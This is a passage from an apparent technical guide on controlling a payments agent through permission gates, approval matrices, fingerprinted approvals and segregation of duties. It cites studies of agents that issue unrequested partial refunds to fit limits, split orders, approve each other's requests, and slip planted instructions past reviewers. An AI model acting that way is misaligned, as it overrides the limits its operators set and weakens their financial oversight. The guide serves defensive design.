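
Tiffany and colleagues limit the damage in other ways. Their system gives the model only the text it needs to answer each narrow question, which leaves less room for planted instructions. The answer can add a restriction but never remove one, so a fooled model can't permit anything the rest of the policy forbids. In their security analysis, they assume that attackers have fooled every check. The model still wrongly refuses some actions because it reads too literally. In one case, it rejected an update to a rent "standing order" because the database stored it as a one-time payment.

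The complaint check follows the same principle, since it can hold an invoice but can't release one that another rule blocks. A model should not decide from an email whether a manager has approved a payment. It could judge correctly that the email expresses approval but can't know whether the manager wrote it. The 2% figure also assumes ordinary messages, and a fraudster who can choose the wording may succeed much more often.

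### Every route to the same effect

The bank's website is only one way for the agent to move money without passing the gate. The agent might also add a row to a spreadsheet that the payment system imports overnight or email a colleague, "Please pay this today." The developer should therefore list every way the agent could cause money to leave the account. Yu and colleagues found a less obvious route in their banking tests. Their rule about unknown recipients covered sending and scheduling payments but not editing a scheduled payment. An attack used that operation, and only a broader rule against changes the user hadn't requested stopped it.

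The safest control for the bank's website is to keep the password from the agent. FORGE's gate can add a credential to a web request after approving it, so the agent never holds one. If the agent has to click through the site itself, the page is another fact that can change. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes pages that change after an agent chooses a button but before it clicks, so the click does something else.

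When payments are imported from a spreadsheet, the gate has to check each row as a separate payment and store a fingerprint of the file. The payment system should reject any file that doesn't match the fingerprint. General-purpose tools are harder to control because they can do almost anything. Tiffany and colleagues denied their agents a tool for running arbitrary Python code and required rules for each terminal command. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Anthropic's reviewing model for coding agents, found that the model missed more than the company had reported, partly because file edits went unchecked.

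An email to a colleague can't be checked the same way, because its effect depends on what the colleague does next. The distributor can send payments made by staff through the same gate, where R1, R3 and R4 apply to whoever submits the payment. It can also label the agent's emails so that nobody mistakes the agent's requests for a manager's instructions.

The list of routes also goes out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can start sending data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same, so each tool update needs another review.

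The distributor can find routes that nobody listed by comparing the gate's log with the bank statement every day. Any payment without a matching verdict went around the gate. The comparison needs a record that the agent's own software doesn't write. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log written by an agent's software. A tamper-evident chain over that log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

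## Enforcing approval limits

The distributor's board can't approve every order, so it delegates authority to spend. Under R1, the agent may spend up to €5,000 alone, and larger sums need approval from people with higher limits. The authority to spend is separate from the authority to prepare spending for someone else to approve. *Provable Authority* (2026), which describes a protocol for proving who authorized a transaction, gives the example of an agent that may propose a payment above its limit to Jane, an employee whose authority covers it. Jane's approval applies only to that payment and leaves the agent's standing limit unchanged.

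An approval matrix sets out R1 by action and amount:

| Action | Amount | Required approver |
|---|---|---|
| Place an order | Up to €5,000 | Nobody |
| Place an order | Over €5,000, up to €50,000 | Budget manager |
| Place an order | Over €50,000 | Budget manager and finance director |
| Increase an order | Any | Whoever the new total requires |
| Pay an invoice within an approved order | Up to the unpaid part of the order | Nobody further |
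| Pay any other invoice | Any | Same bands as for orders |

### What the €5,000 applies to

R1 limits "spending", which could mean the value of an order or the size of a payment. If the limits applied only to payments, the agent could order goods for €12,000 and pay in three installments of €4,000, and no manager would see the purchase. The matrix therefore applies the limits when the agent places the order, before the distributor owes anything.

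The finance director has to settle four more points before a developer can encode the matrix.

| Point | Possible answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Include it | An order of €4,500 before tax needs a manager |
| Currency | Use the central bank's rate on the order date, and keep it for later invoices | A dollar order that counted as €4,954 doesn't need a manager later because the dollar rose |
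| Recurring contracts | Count the whole minimum term | Software at €450 a month for 36 months counts as €16,200 |
| Later increases | Count the new total | Adding €600 to a €4,800 order makes €5,400, which needs a manager |

A gate that checked only the monthly fee or only the €600 increase would let both purchases through. A contract with no end date has no total, so the company might count twelve months of fees instead. If a contract renews automatically, someone has to approve the new term before the cancellation deadline.

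### Three orders of €4,900

A limit on single orders is easy to get around. Suppose the agent buys warehouse racking from one supplier in three orders of €4,900. Each order passes R1, but together they come to €14,700, which needs a budget manager's approval.

An agent may split an order to stay under a limit without intending to evade it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested support agents whose role allowed refunds of up to $500. An operator asked for an immediate refund of $1,200, and the correct response was to refer the request to someone with more authority. When the refund tool had no limit of its own, the agents issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through, but in nine of 60 trials the agent issued a smaller refund that the customer hadn't agreed to. An agent that reduces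 a request to fit the limit might also divide an order into pieces that fit.

To enforce R2, the gate can calculate a running total T for each proposed order i, where a is an order's amount and W is the length of the time window:

```
T(i) = a(i) + the sum of a(j) over every earlier order j
       that is related to i and at most W days older
```

The gate then looks up T(i) in the matrix instead of a(i). The first racking order has a total of €4,900 and passes. The second brings the total to €9,800, so the gate sends it to a budget manager, who sees both orders.

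The sum should include orders that a manager has already approved. Otherwise, a buyer who split €60,000 of racking into five orders would never need the finance director's approval. The sum should also include every buyer's orders, because three agents could otherwise avoid the approval limit by placing one racking order each.

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes similar rules for capping employees' spending on AI models. Each rule combines a scope, a time window and a threshold. One example rule emails the user at 90% of a monthly allowance and blocks further use at 100%. For R2, a rolling window works better than a calendar month, because calendar-month totals would never combine an order on March 31 with one on April 1.

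### Choosing the window and the meaning of "related"

A wide window or a loose definition of "related" holds up honest purchases. Suppose the distributor places these orders:

| Date | Supplier | Goods | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, 4 and 6 | Nordlager | Racking | €4,900 each |
| March 25 | Nordlager | Forklift repair | €2,000 |
| March 27 | Kessler | Shelf labels | €1,500 |
| May 11 | Nordlager | Safety signs | €800 |

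Only the racking orders form a single purchase, so sending any other order to a manager is a false refusal, though a temporary one. Every setting below holds the second and third racking orders, but the settings differ in which other orders they hold.

| Orders count as related if they share | Window | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier and a kind of goods | 7 days | None |
| A supplier | 30 days | Forklift repair |
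| A supplier | 90 days | Forklift repair, safety signs |
| The warehouse budget | 90 days | Forklift repair, shelf labels, safety signs |

With a 90-day window, an €800 order for safety signs needs a manager's approval because the window still includes racking bought more than nine weeks earlier. The narrowest setting causes no false refusals in this example, but it is the easiest to get around. Under that setting, all three racking orders would pass if they were placed ten days apart.

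No setting can test intent, so the running total serves as a stricter proxy for R2. The finance director could have it cover orders from the same supplier within 30 days, then let managers approve a named purchase, such as up to €20,000 of racking until April 30. Racking orders would count toward that ceiling and not toward the running total that applies to a forklift repair. A manager has to decide which orders belong to the purchase, because an agent that labeled its own orders could use the labels to split them.

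### Several agents drawing on one budget

A running total can fail when two agents place orders at the same moment, because neither order is yet in the history. Shared budgets have the same weakness. Suppose the warehouse has €5,000 left for March and two agents each propose a €4,000 order. Each agent checks the balance, finds enough money and places its order, and together they overspend by €3,000.

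The gate can prevent this by reserving the money before either order goes out. *Agent libOS* (2026), which presents software for running agents, distinguishes a preliminary check, which holds nothing, from a reservation, which sets aside the most an operation could use. Its budgets cover computing resources, but the same steps work for money:

1. The gate checks the balance and reserves €4,000 for the first agent in one indivisible step. Only €1,000 remains, so the second agent's reservation fails.
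2. If the supplier confirms a price of €3,850, the gate records that amount and returns €150 to the budget.
3. If the order certainly never went out, the gate releases the full €4,000.
4. If the connection failed and nobody knows whether the supplier received the order, the gate counts the full €4,000 as spent until someone finds out.

A reservation shows only that money is available, so the order must still satisfy the other rules. R2's running total should include reserved amounts as well as completed orders.

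*Agent libOS* uses one shared budget, but a company can also divide a budget among its agents. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that hands work to another gives up part of its own allowance, so the two can't spend the same money, but one agent may run out while another has money left. An early version of the software also let an agent raise its own allowance by handing over a negative amount. The distributor could make a similar mistake by letting an agent lower R2's total with a credit note that the supplier never issued.

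*Token Budgets* (2026) reports a small test in a single deployment, in which four agents drew on one $0.05 budget at the same time without exceeding it. The paper notes that an ordinary counter is enough for one agent, but that it is harder to keep agents that share a budget from getting around the cap.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose nobody approved the order behind the €12,000 scanner invoice, so the payment needs a budget manager. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway that turns an agent's requests for changes into drafts by default. An approval at the distributor could follow the same pattern:

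1. The agent's call becomes a draft. The gate checks the rules that a manager can't waive, reserves €12,000 and selects a budget manager whom R3 doesn't exclude.
2. The manager sees the supplier, invoice, amount and bank account, taken from company records and not from the agent's summary. The screen also shows why the payment needs approval, any related orders and any missing facts.
3. The manager approves, and the approval system stores a fingerprint of the payment.
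4. Just before releasing the payment, the gate calculates the fingerprint again and rechecks any facts that may have changed.
5. If everything matches, the gate marks the approval as used and releases the payment. The same approval can't authorize a second one.
6. If nobody uses the approval within two working days, it expires and the gate returns the €12,000 to the budget.

Zhu and colleagues define the fingerprint as:

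> h = H(C(t, x, I(t, x)))

Here t is the tool, x is the call's arguments, and I is a summary of its impact. C converts these to a standard form so that trivial formatting differences don't matter. H is a hash function, which computes a fingerprint that is practically certain to change if any input does. If the agent gets approval for €12,000 and then submits €12,500, the fingerprints differ and the gate refuses the payment.

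A fingerprint can still match even if the company's records have changed since the approval. The distributor's call contains a supplier number but no bank account, so someone could change the stored account without altering the call. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer an optional second fingerprint that covers the state of the relevant records. If those records have changed by the time of execution, the gateway blocks the action, and the agent should prepare the request again and get a new approval.

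The simplest policy is to require a new approval after any change, even a reduction. If the supplier corrects the invoice to €11,400 for the 38 scanners that arrived, the manager has to approve the new amount. This takes a little time, but nobody has to decide which changes are harmless.

The agent also shouldn't be able to pay without the approval. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out an operation only if it matches the approved description.

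### What the approver sees

An approver who sees only the agent's next step can miss a violation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send summary totals to an external auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request seems harmless because the recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary.

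The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
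| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and real approvers, who rarely see a violation, may be less alert. For the third racking order, the distributor's screen should at least show that the order brings related purchases to €14,700.

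### When approval becomes routine

More informative screens take longer to read. At the median times in the study, a manager with 60 requests a day would spend about 16 minutes a day on short descriptions, or 33 minutes on the most detailed organized screen.

People also review less carefully as prompts repeat. In the trial where testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, Anthropic found that the rate fell to around 5% after 50 or more prompts. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts didn't make the effects clear (some reports involved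 both).

Cutting the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

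The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set rules blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged every action. The rule-setting group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached it. The designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why people approved more.

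An "ask" rule protects the company only if the approver rejects the requests they should. This is another reason for the gate to block any invoice without a delivery receipt instead of asking for approval. The distributor could also test its approvers by occasionally adding fake requests with wrong bank accounts and counting how many they catch, provided that the payment system can't execute them.

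### One approval for a whole batch

A manager could approve 40 invoices at once instead of opening each one. UK payment rules permit something similar. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that confirms a batch of online payments must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees, but the wording doesn't mention the amount for each payee. A batch that pays €10,000 to one supplier and €2,000 to another has the same total and payees as a batch with the two amounts swapped, so the distributor's fingerprint should cover every row.

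A manager may also approve a batch without reading it. A batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, according to one question submitted to the European Banking Authority. Another question was whether the payer needs to know about every payee.

Batches work best for payments that don't need individual review, such as matched invoices from long-standing suppliers. The gate can remove any invoice from a supplier that is new or whose bank details recently changed, and request separate approval for it. Batching shouldn't change who must approve. Eight unrelated invoices of €10,000 each still need only a budget manager's approval, even though the batch totals €80,000.

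### Emergency overrides

Suppose a pipe bursts in the warehouse on a Saturday night, the repair costs €9,000 and no budget manager answers the phone. If R1 allows no exception, staff may split the order or borrow a manager's password. An emergency override would let a named duty manager approve the repair, up to perhaps €15,000, after recording a reason. The override should cover one order, expire within hours and alert the finance director immediately. It should never waive R6. The agent may prepare the request but not declare the emergency, because a fraudster can mark an invoice "urgent" to trigger the override.

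A developer can easily make an override too broad. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, lets a user have both everyday and emergency policies, with different thresholds. It approves a payment automatically if the payment passes every check in any one policy. Unless the emergency policy has another restriction, such as a time window, ordinary payments can use its higher limit too. The distributor's gate should ignore the emergency limit until an authorized person activates it.

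On the next working day, someone other than the duty manager should review whether the repair was urgent and whether anyone tried to reach a budget manager. Even if the finance director agrees with the decision, the log should still record an override, because R1 requires approval before spending. The repair also counts toward R2's running total. If the same problem keeps causing overrides, the distributor probably needs a budget manager on call at weekends.

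### Loosening limits in stages

A new agent has no track record, so a company may want to start with tighter limits than R1 and relax them later. Utah is doing this with prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorized pilot in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't cover oral drugs or severe acne.

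For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which extends to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterward. In the third stage, a physician reviews only a sample each week.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which relies on the company's description, differs on some details. It reports that two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and that review in the third stage covers a monthly sample of 10% plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first two stages must last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial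 Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to sign any change to the protocol, so the company can't loosen its limits alone.

These thresholds provide limited evidence about rare harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.6% if there are 500 patients. Sampling also misses rare mistakes. If five prescriptions in a month are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of them. Reviewing every reported side effect helps because it doesn't depend on the sample.

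Staged review also didn't prevent objections to an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot.

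The distributor could adapt the stages like this:

| Invoices handled | What the agent may pay alone | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Nothing | An employee approves every payment beforehand |
| 101 to 500 | Up to €1,000, to suppliers it has paid before | An employee reviews every payment the next day |
| After 500 | Up to €5,000, as R1 allows | An employee reviews a weekly sample and every payment that someone questions |

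The middle stage has a low limit because the distributor may not be able to recover a mistaken bank transfer the next day. The finance director should approve each move to a looser stage, but can relax only the company's own limits. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, made a similar point about Utah when she told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state pilot can waive state requirements but not federal ones.

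The distributor also needs rules for moving the agent back. A payment to the wrong account could return it to the first stage. So could a new model version, since the old version's record may not predict how the new one behaves.

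## Enforcing segregation of duties

A budget manager can invent a supplier, approve its invoices and keep the money if each invoice is within the manager's approval limit. Segregation of duties makes this fraud harder to commit and to hide. An employee who pays a false invoice can explain the payment away if they also check the bank statement, but a colleague checking it may ask what the company bought.

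Simon and Zurko (1997) explain in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that when duties are segregated, fraud takes a conspiracy of at least two people, which raises the risk of getting caught. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) give another reason to segregate duties. A computer usually can't observe the real world, so it can't tell whether an order of 40 scanners arrived. If different people order the goods, count them and pay for them, a false entry by one is likely to conflict with the others' entries. Clark and Wilson also suggest choosing the people for each step at random, so that two dishonest employees could work together only by chance.

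### The main forms

The table applies the main forms of segregation to two roles, one that creates supplier records and one that approves payments.

| Form | Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may hold both roles | Too rigid for a company with few staff |
| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles but not use them at the same time | The person can use one role, log out and return in the other |
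| Object-based | A person may use both roles, but never on the same item | Blocks harmless second actions on an item |

Static segregation is the easiest to program, but Simon and Zurko consider it unrealistic because people often have good reasons to act in both roles. It can also fail when someone changes jobs. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri give the example of Bob, who orders goods, loses his permission to order, and then gets permission to authorize payments. Bob never holds both permissions at once, but he can now authorize payment for his own order.

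Simple dynamic segregation is weaker still. Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't enforce segregation at all, because one person can complete a task over two sessions. It limits the damage someone can do in a single session, which is a matter of least privilege.

Rules about the same item avoid both problems, but they need a history. Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed attaching the history to the item itself. Sandhu's later example is a voucher that one clerk prepares, a supervisor approves, and a different clerk turns into a check. The voucher starts with a list of roles, and names replace the roles as people complete the steps:

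```
prepare: clerk            prepare: Tom
approve: supervisor  ->   approve: Dick
issue:   clerk            issue:   clerk
```

If Tom tries to issue the check, the system blocks him because his name is already on the voucher. He can still issue checks for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

Simon and Zurko generalize this into history-based segregation, in which nobody may perform every step of a task on the same item or group of related items. A person can then take two harmless steps on one invoice, or different steps on different invoices.

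### R3 as a constraint on one supplier's history

R3 forbids anyone who creates or changes a supplier record from approving a payment to that supplier, so it connects the record and the payment. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, describes almost the same rule, under which a supervisor who created an account may not approve checks for it. The account stores the supervisor's name so that the system can enforce the rule.

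Simon and Zurko represent history as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and items. Each entry H(u, a, t) is 1 if person u has performed action a on item t, and 0 otherwise. R3 then becomes:

> No person u may approve a payment p to a supplier s if H(u, create, s) = 1 or H(u, change, s) = 1.

Suppose Elena, the finance director, created the record for Nordlager in January, and Tom, a budget manager, corrected its address in March. Their entries are both 1, so neither may approve a payment to Nordlager. Maria, the other budget manager, did not create or edit the record, so she may approve the €12,000 invoice.

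The formula leaves several decisions to the developer and the financial controller, who owns R3:

- **Later changes.** If Maria approves the payment on Monday and changes Nordlager's bank account on Tuesday, her entry was 0 when she approved, so the gate's final check before payment must include R3.
- **Several logins.** Simon and Zurko stress that duties must be divided between users, "not just principals", meaning the identities under which users act. If Elena has an everyday login and an administrator's login, the gate has to treat them as one person.
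- **Merged records.** When someone merges two records for one supplier, the new record needs the names from both histories.
- **Payments without an approver.** R1 lets the agent pay up to €5,000 alone. If R3 covered only formal approvals, the agent could create a supplier and pay it €4,900. The gate should treat whoever issues such a payment as its approver.
- **Old changes.** R3 has no time limit, so correcting one digit of a postcode excludes a manager forever. The controller could add a limit, but a patient fraudster could wait for it to pass.

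Storage isn't a serious problem. Sandhu notes that a voucher has only a few steps, while an account can have an unlimited number of debits and credits. Checking R3 requires only the names of the people who have created or changed the record, so a thousand edits by three people require storing only three names.

### Why role assignments are hard to check

Many companies try to enforce segregation by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive. Li and colleagues show that this can fail. In their example, a task has four steps: ordering goods, checking the invoice, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorizing payment. The policy requires at least three people for the task and forbids anyone from both ordering the goods and authorizing payment.

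| Employee | Roles | Steps the roles allow |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | Confirm the goods, authorize payment |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | Check the invoice, order goods |

Neither employee can both order and pay, but together they can do everything, so the company fails the three-person requirement. To detect this kind of failure when a task requires k people, a program must confirm that no group of k − 1 has all the permissions for the task. With 200 employees, that takes 200 checks when k is 2, 19,900 when k is 3, and about 2.5 billion when k is 6.

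Li and colleagues proved that the general problem is coNP-complete. No known method solves every large case of such problems quickly. Checking whether employees obey a list of mutually exclusive roles is fast, but verifying that the list enforces the policy is also coNP-complete. This holds even if each exclusion covers just two roles and the policy only requires that no single person can complete the task.

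An adequate list of role exclusions can also stop working when a role gains a permission. In the example, Li and colleagues forbid anyone to hold two of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance roles, or to combine Finance with Engineering or Quality, the two roles that can order goods. This works while only Finance can authorize payments. If an administrator gives Warehouse that permission too, someone with both the Engineering and Warehouse roles can order goods and authorize payment for them without breaking any exclusion.

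The distributor can avoid most of this difficulty because R3 concerns what one person has done to one supplier, which the gate can check with a lookup. Role checks are still useful for finding employees who have more permissions than they need.

### Finding people who can finish the task

Enforcing segregation of duties can make a task impossible to complete without breaking a rule. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012) study how to detect this in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*. The input is a set of steps, a list of who may perform each one, and constraints such as "different people must sign and countersign the delivery note". A plan assigns one person to each step, and is valid if everyone has permission for their steps and the plan satisfies every constraint. An algorithm for the problem must find a valid plan or report that none exists.

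Trying every plan soon becomes impractical, since six steps and 50 people give 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, plans. *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2013) recounts Wang and Li's proof that the problem is NP-hard even if the only constraints require different people for certain pairs of steps. This version of the problem resembles coloring the points of a network so that connected points have different colors, with steps as points and people as colors.

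Wang and Li found that when constraints require steps to be done by different people or by the same person, the problem can be solved in time f(k) · nᵈ, where k is the number of steps, n is the size of the problem and d is a constant. The function f may grow very fast, but business tasks usually have few steps, and adding employees increases the running time only polynomially. An algorithm with this kind of running time is unlikely to exist for arbitrary constraints.

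The program must repeat this check as people take steps, because a permitted step can make the rest of the task impossible. Suppose Nordlager's €12,000 invoice can't be paid until someone updates the supplier's bank details. Maria is the only budget manager R3 doesn't exclude. If she enters the new details, nobody can approve the payment. The gate should detect this in advance and assign the update to a clerk.

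### A €60,000 invoice that nobody can approve

Suppose Nordlager sends a €60,000 invoice for racking and nobody approved the order behind it. Under R1, the payment needs a budget manager and the finance director. There are only two possible plans:

| Budget manager | Finance director | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | Elena | Breaks R3, because Elena created the record |
| Tom | Elena | Breaks R3, because Elena created the record and Tom changed it |

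No valid set of approvers exists. The gate should report this at once instead of asking Maria for an approval that can't complete the payment. It could have warned Elena in January that creating the record would prevent her from approving any payment to Nordlager, and that no one else could approve payments above €50,000.

The company has several ways out:

| Way out | What happens | Main weakness |
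|---|---|---|
| Appoint a substitute | The board authorizes the managing director to approve in Elena's place | Slow, unless the policy names a substitute in advance |
| Redo the record | A clerk with no earlier role repeats every check and creates a new record | Fails if the clerk just copies Elena's entries |
| Change the name on the record | A clerk takes responsibility for the existing entries | The entries are still Elena's |
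| Waive R3 once | The board lets Elena approve, and an auditor reviews the payment | Elena has now performed both steps |

Sandhu supports the middle two for vouchers. If a supervisor fills in a form while the clerk is at lunch and no other supervisor is available to approve it, the clerk can put their own name on it after lunch, and the first supervisor can then approve it. That may be harmless for a voucher, but for Nordlager it would let Elena approve payments to a supplier she might have invented. Redoing the record is safer, but someone other than Elena must authorize it. Otherwise, any excluded manager could get around R3 by having a colleague create a duplicate record.

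*Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) takes a more general approach to cases like this, assigning a penalty to each broken rule and searching for the plan with the lowest total. This could help the board compare exceptions, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty for breaching R3 should be.

A substitute is probably the best choice here. At 10% interest, paying ten days late costs about €164 plus the €40 for recovery costs, much less than the €60,000 a false supplier could take. Elena could also delegate her authority to a deputy, which R3's wording allows, but a deputy may hesitate to question a supplier their own manager introduced.

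### When two agents count as two parties

The rules so far assume that two people are separate parties. Each person has a login, can refuse a colleague's request and may report it. Two agents may differ only in name, so the distributor has to decide what makes them count as separate parties.

Segregation of duties between two agents depends on separate authority and independent judgment. Their authority is separate if neither can bring about the outcome using only its own permissions. Their judgment is independent if a mistake or attack that affects one doesn't make the same failure more likely in the other.

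| What the agents share | Is their authority separate? | Is their judgment independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | No: the gate can't tell them apart | Different models may disagree, but either agent can act as both |
| Operator | Not against the operator, who can instruct both | Not if the operator gives both the same false instruction |
| One created the other | Only if the creator can't control the new agent's permissions | Doubtful: the creator may write its instructions |
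| Model | Yes, if credentials and permissions differ | Only partly: the same text may mislead both |

The gate should always treat agents that share credentials as one party. If agents share an operator, the gate can apply R3 to the operator. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2015) covers constraints on groups of users, which can express a rule such as "the two steps need agents from different operators".

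Sandhu argued in 1990 that even when programs make the decisions, three separate programs should prepare, approve and issue a check, and no single programmer should be able to modify all three. He was responding to the argument that one program might as well do all three steps, as long as its programmer doesn't use it. At the distributor, different people should likewise control the instructions and permissions of the agent that maintains suppliers and those of the agent that pays them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) follows the same principle by requiring two distinct human identities to change the rules that govern its agents.

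An agent that creates other agents needs closer control. In *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), a system from Amazon researchers, a new agent can't receive more authority than its creator has, and no agent can grant authority to itself. These rules stop authority from growing, but they don't make the new agent an independent second party. If the payables agent may approve payments, it could create a helper with the same permission and tell it to approve. The gate should therefore add each agent's history to the other's. If the helper changes Nordlager's address, R3 then excludes both agents.

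Agents that use different models may still make the same mistake if they rely on the same false information. Two agents that read a forged delivery receipt may both conclude that the goods arrived. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* therefore bases security on independent channels of information rather than on trust in any one component. One agent could read the invoice while another gets the quantity directly from the warehouse system.

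### Measuring who can act alone

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, present a way to check whether a payment needs two agents, which an organization chart can't show. They list outcomes that matter and look for every minimal group of participants that can produce each one. A group is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from producing the outcome.

In the banking example, no group can compensate a client if the case handler has no access to payments. If the handler gets direct access, the handler alone is sufficient. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer has to approve them, the minimal group contains both.

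Chen and colleagues then calculate how many outcomes a system can produce and the average size of the smallest group needed for each. They also give each participant a score, averaged over all listed outcomes. A participant earns 1 for an outcome it can produce alone, 1/2 if its smallest group has two members, 1/3 if three, and so on.

The method was applied to 599 outcomes and 13 configurations of three coding agents. In the mode that asks the user for approval, OpenAI's Codex could produce 597 of the outcomes, but 279 of those needed both the agent and the user. In full-access mode, it could produce all 599 alone. Full access therefore raised the share of possible outcomes that Codex could produce alone from 53% to 100%, while adding only two possible outcomes.

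Restricting a single tool sometimes made no difference. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that limits ordinary file editing but leaves other ways to reach the same outcomes. Working alone, the agent could produce the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in building mode. At the distributor, removing the agent's payment tool would likewise make no difference if the agent could still upload a payment file.

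The results also show a difference between a second agent that checks the first and one that duplicates it. When Codex created a helper, the helper had the same score as the main agent and the main agent's score didn't fall, so the system had gained another party that could act alone. In Google's Gemini CLI, by contrast, adding a reviewing model raised the average group size in the default mode from 1.857 to 2.837 without changing the 552 possible outcomes.

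A reviewer can also have too much authority. In one Codex mode, the reviewing model could produce 134 of the outcomes by itself. A payment reviewer shouldn't be able to issue payments or edit supplier records.

These measurements show what is possible, not how often it happens, and they cover coding agents rather than payment systems. If the researchers missed a route, the true number of necessary participants may be lower than they reported. The method also counts every reviewer as a separate participant, even one that approves everything, so it measures reviewers' authority but not their judgment.

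### Letting one agent approve another's work

A second agent can be a useful check if it has its own credentials and can't act alone. An attacker who controls the first agent then has to mislead the second as well. In L3M, one model proposes a risky action and another judges it. The reviewer has no tools, so an attacker who takes it over can make it judge wrongly but can't make it send money. A reviewing agent also doesn't tire after 50 requests, and in Anthropic's trial a reviewing model caught far more planted commands than people did.

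The reviewer may be easier to protect if it never reads the supplier's text. L3M includes a pattern in which an isolated agent reads an untrusted page and can return only "yes", "no" or "unclear". An instruction planted in the page can change the answer, but it can't reach the agent that acts. The distributor could use this pattern to check whether an invoice describes the same goods as the order.

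The main objection to dividing duties between two agents is that they may fail together. Suppose a planted instruction misleads the first agent in 5% of attempts. If the second is equally vulnerable but its errors are independent, the instruction misleads both in 0.25% of attempts. If it misleads the second in 80% of the cases where it misled the first, it misleads both in 4% of attempts, 16 times as many. Using the same model for both agents makes shared failures more likely.

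Segregation also relies partly on fear of discovery, because a dishonest clerk takes a risk by asking a colleague to join a fraud. An agent can simply send another agent a request. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) cites a warning from an industry analysis that agents can approve their own requests by "routing through each other".

The distributor could therefore let a second agent hold or refuse payments, including those up to €5,000 that no manager sees. When R1 sends a payment to a manager, the second agent could advise the manager but should not take the manager's place. The segregation rule also has to apply to direct requests between programs, because hiding the "approve" button on a screen wouldn't stop an agent that never uses the screen. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) requires different people to write and approve a document,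 and enforces this in the programming interface.

### A test of four separate roles

Jing tested segregation of duties on an agent with access to a Windows computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate made of ordinary code returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor checks the approval again before running the action, and an auditor later reviews the log. The agent can't modify the gate, its policy or the log.

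The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 legitimate tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attempts to misuse an approval, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing calculated the main attack rate from the 117 disguised actions that could run.

| Setup | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks refused |
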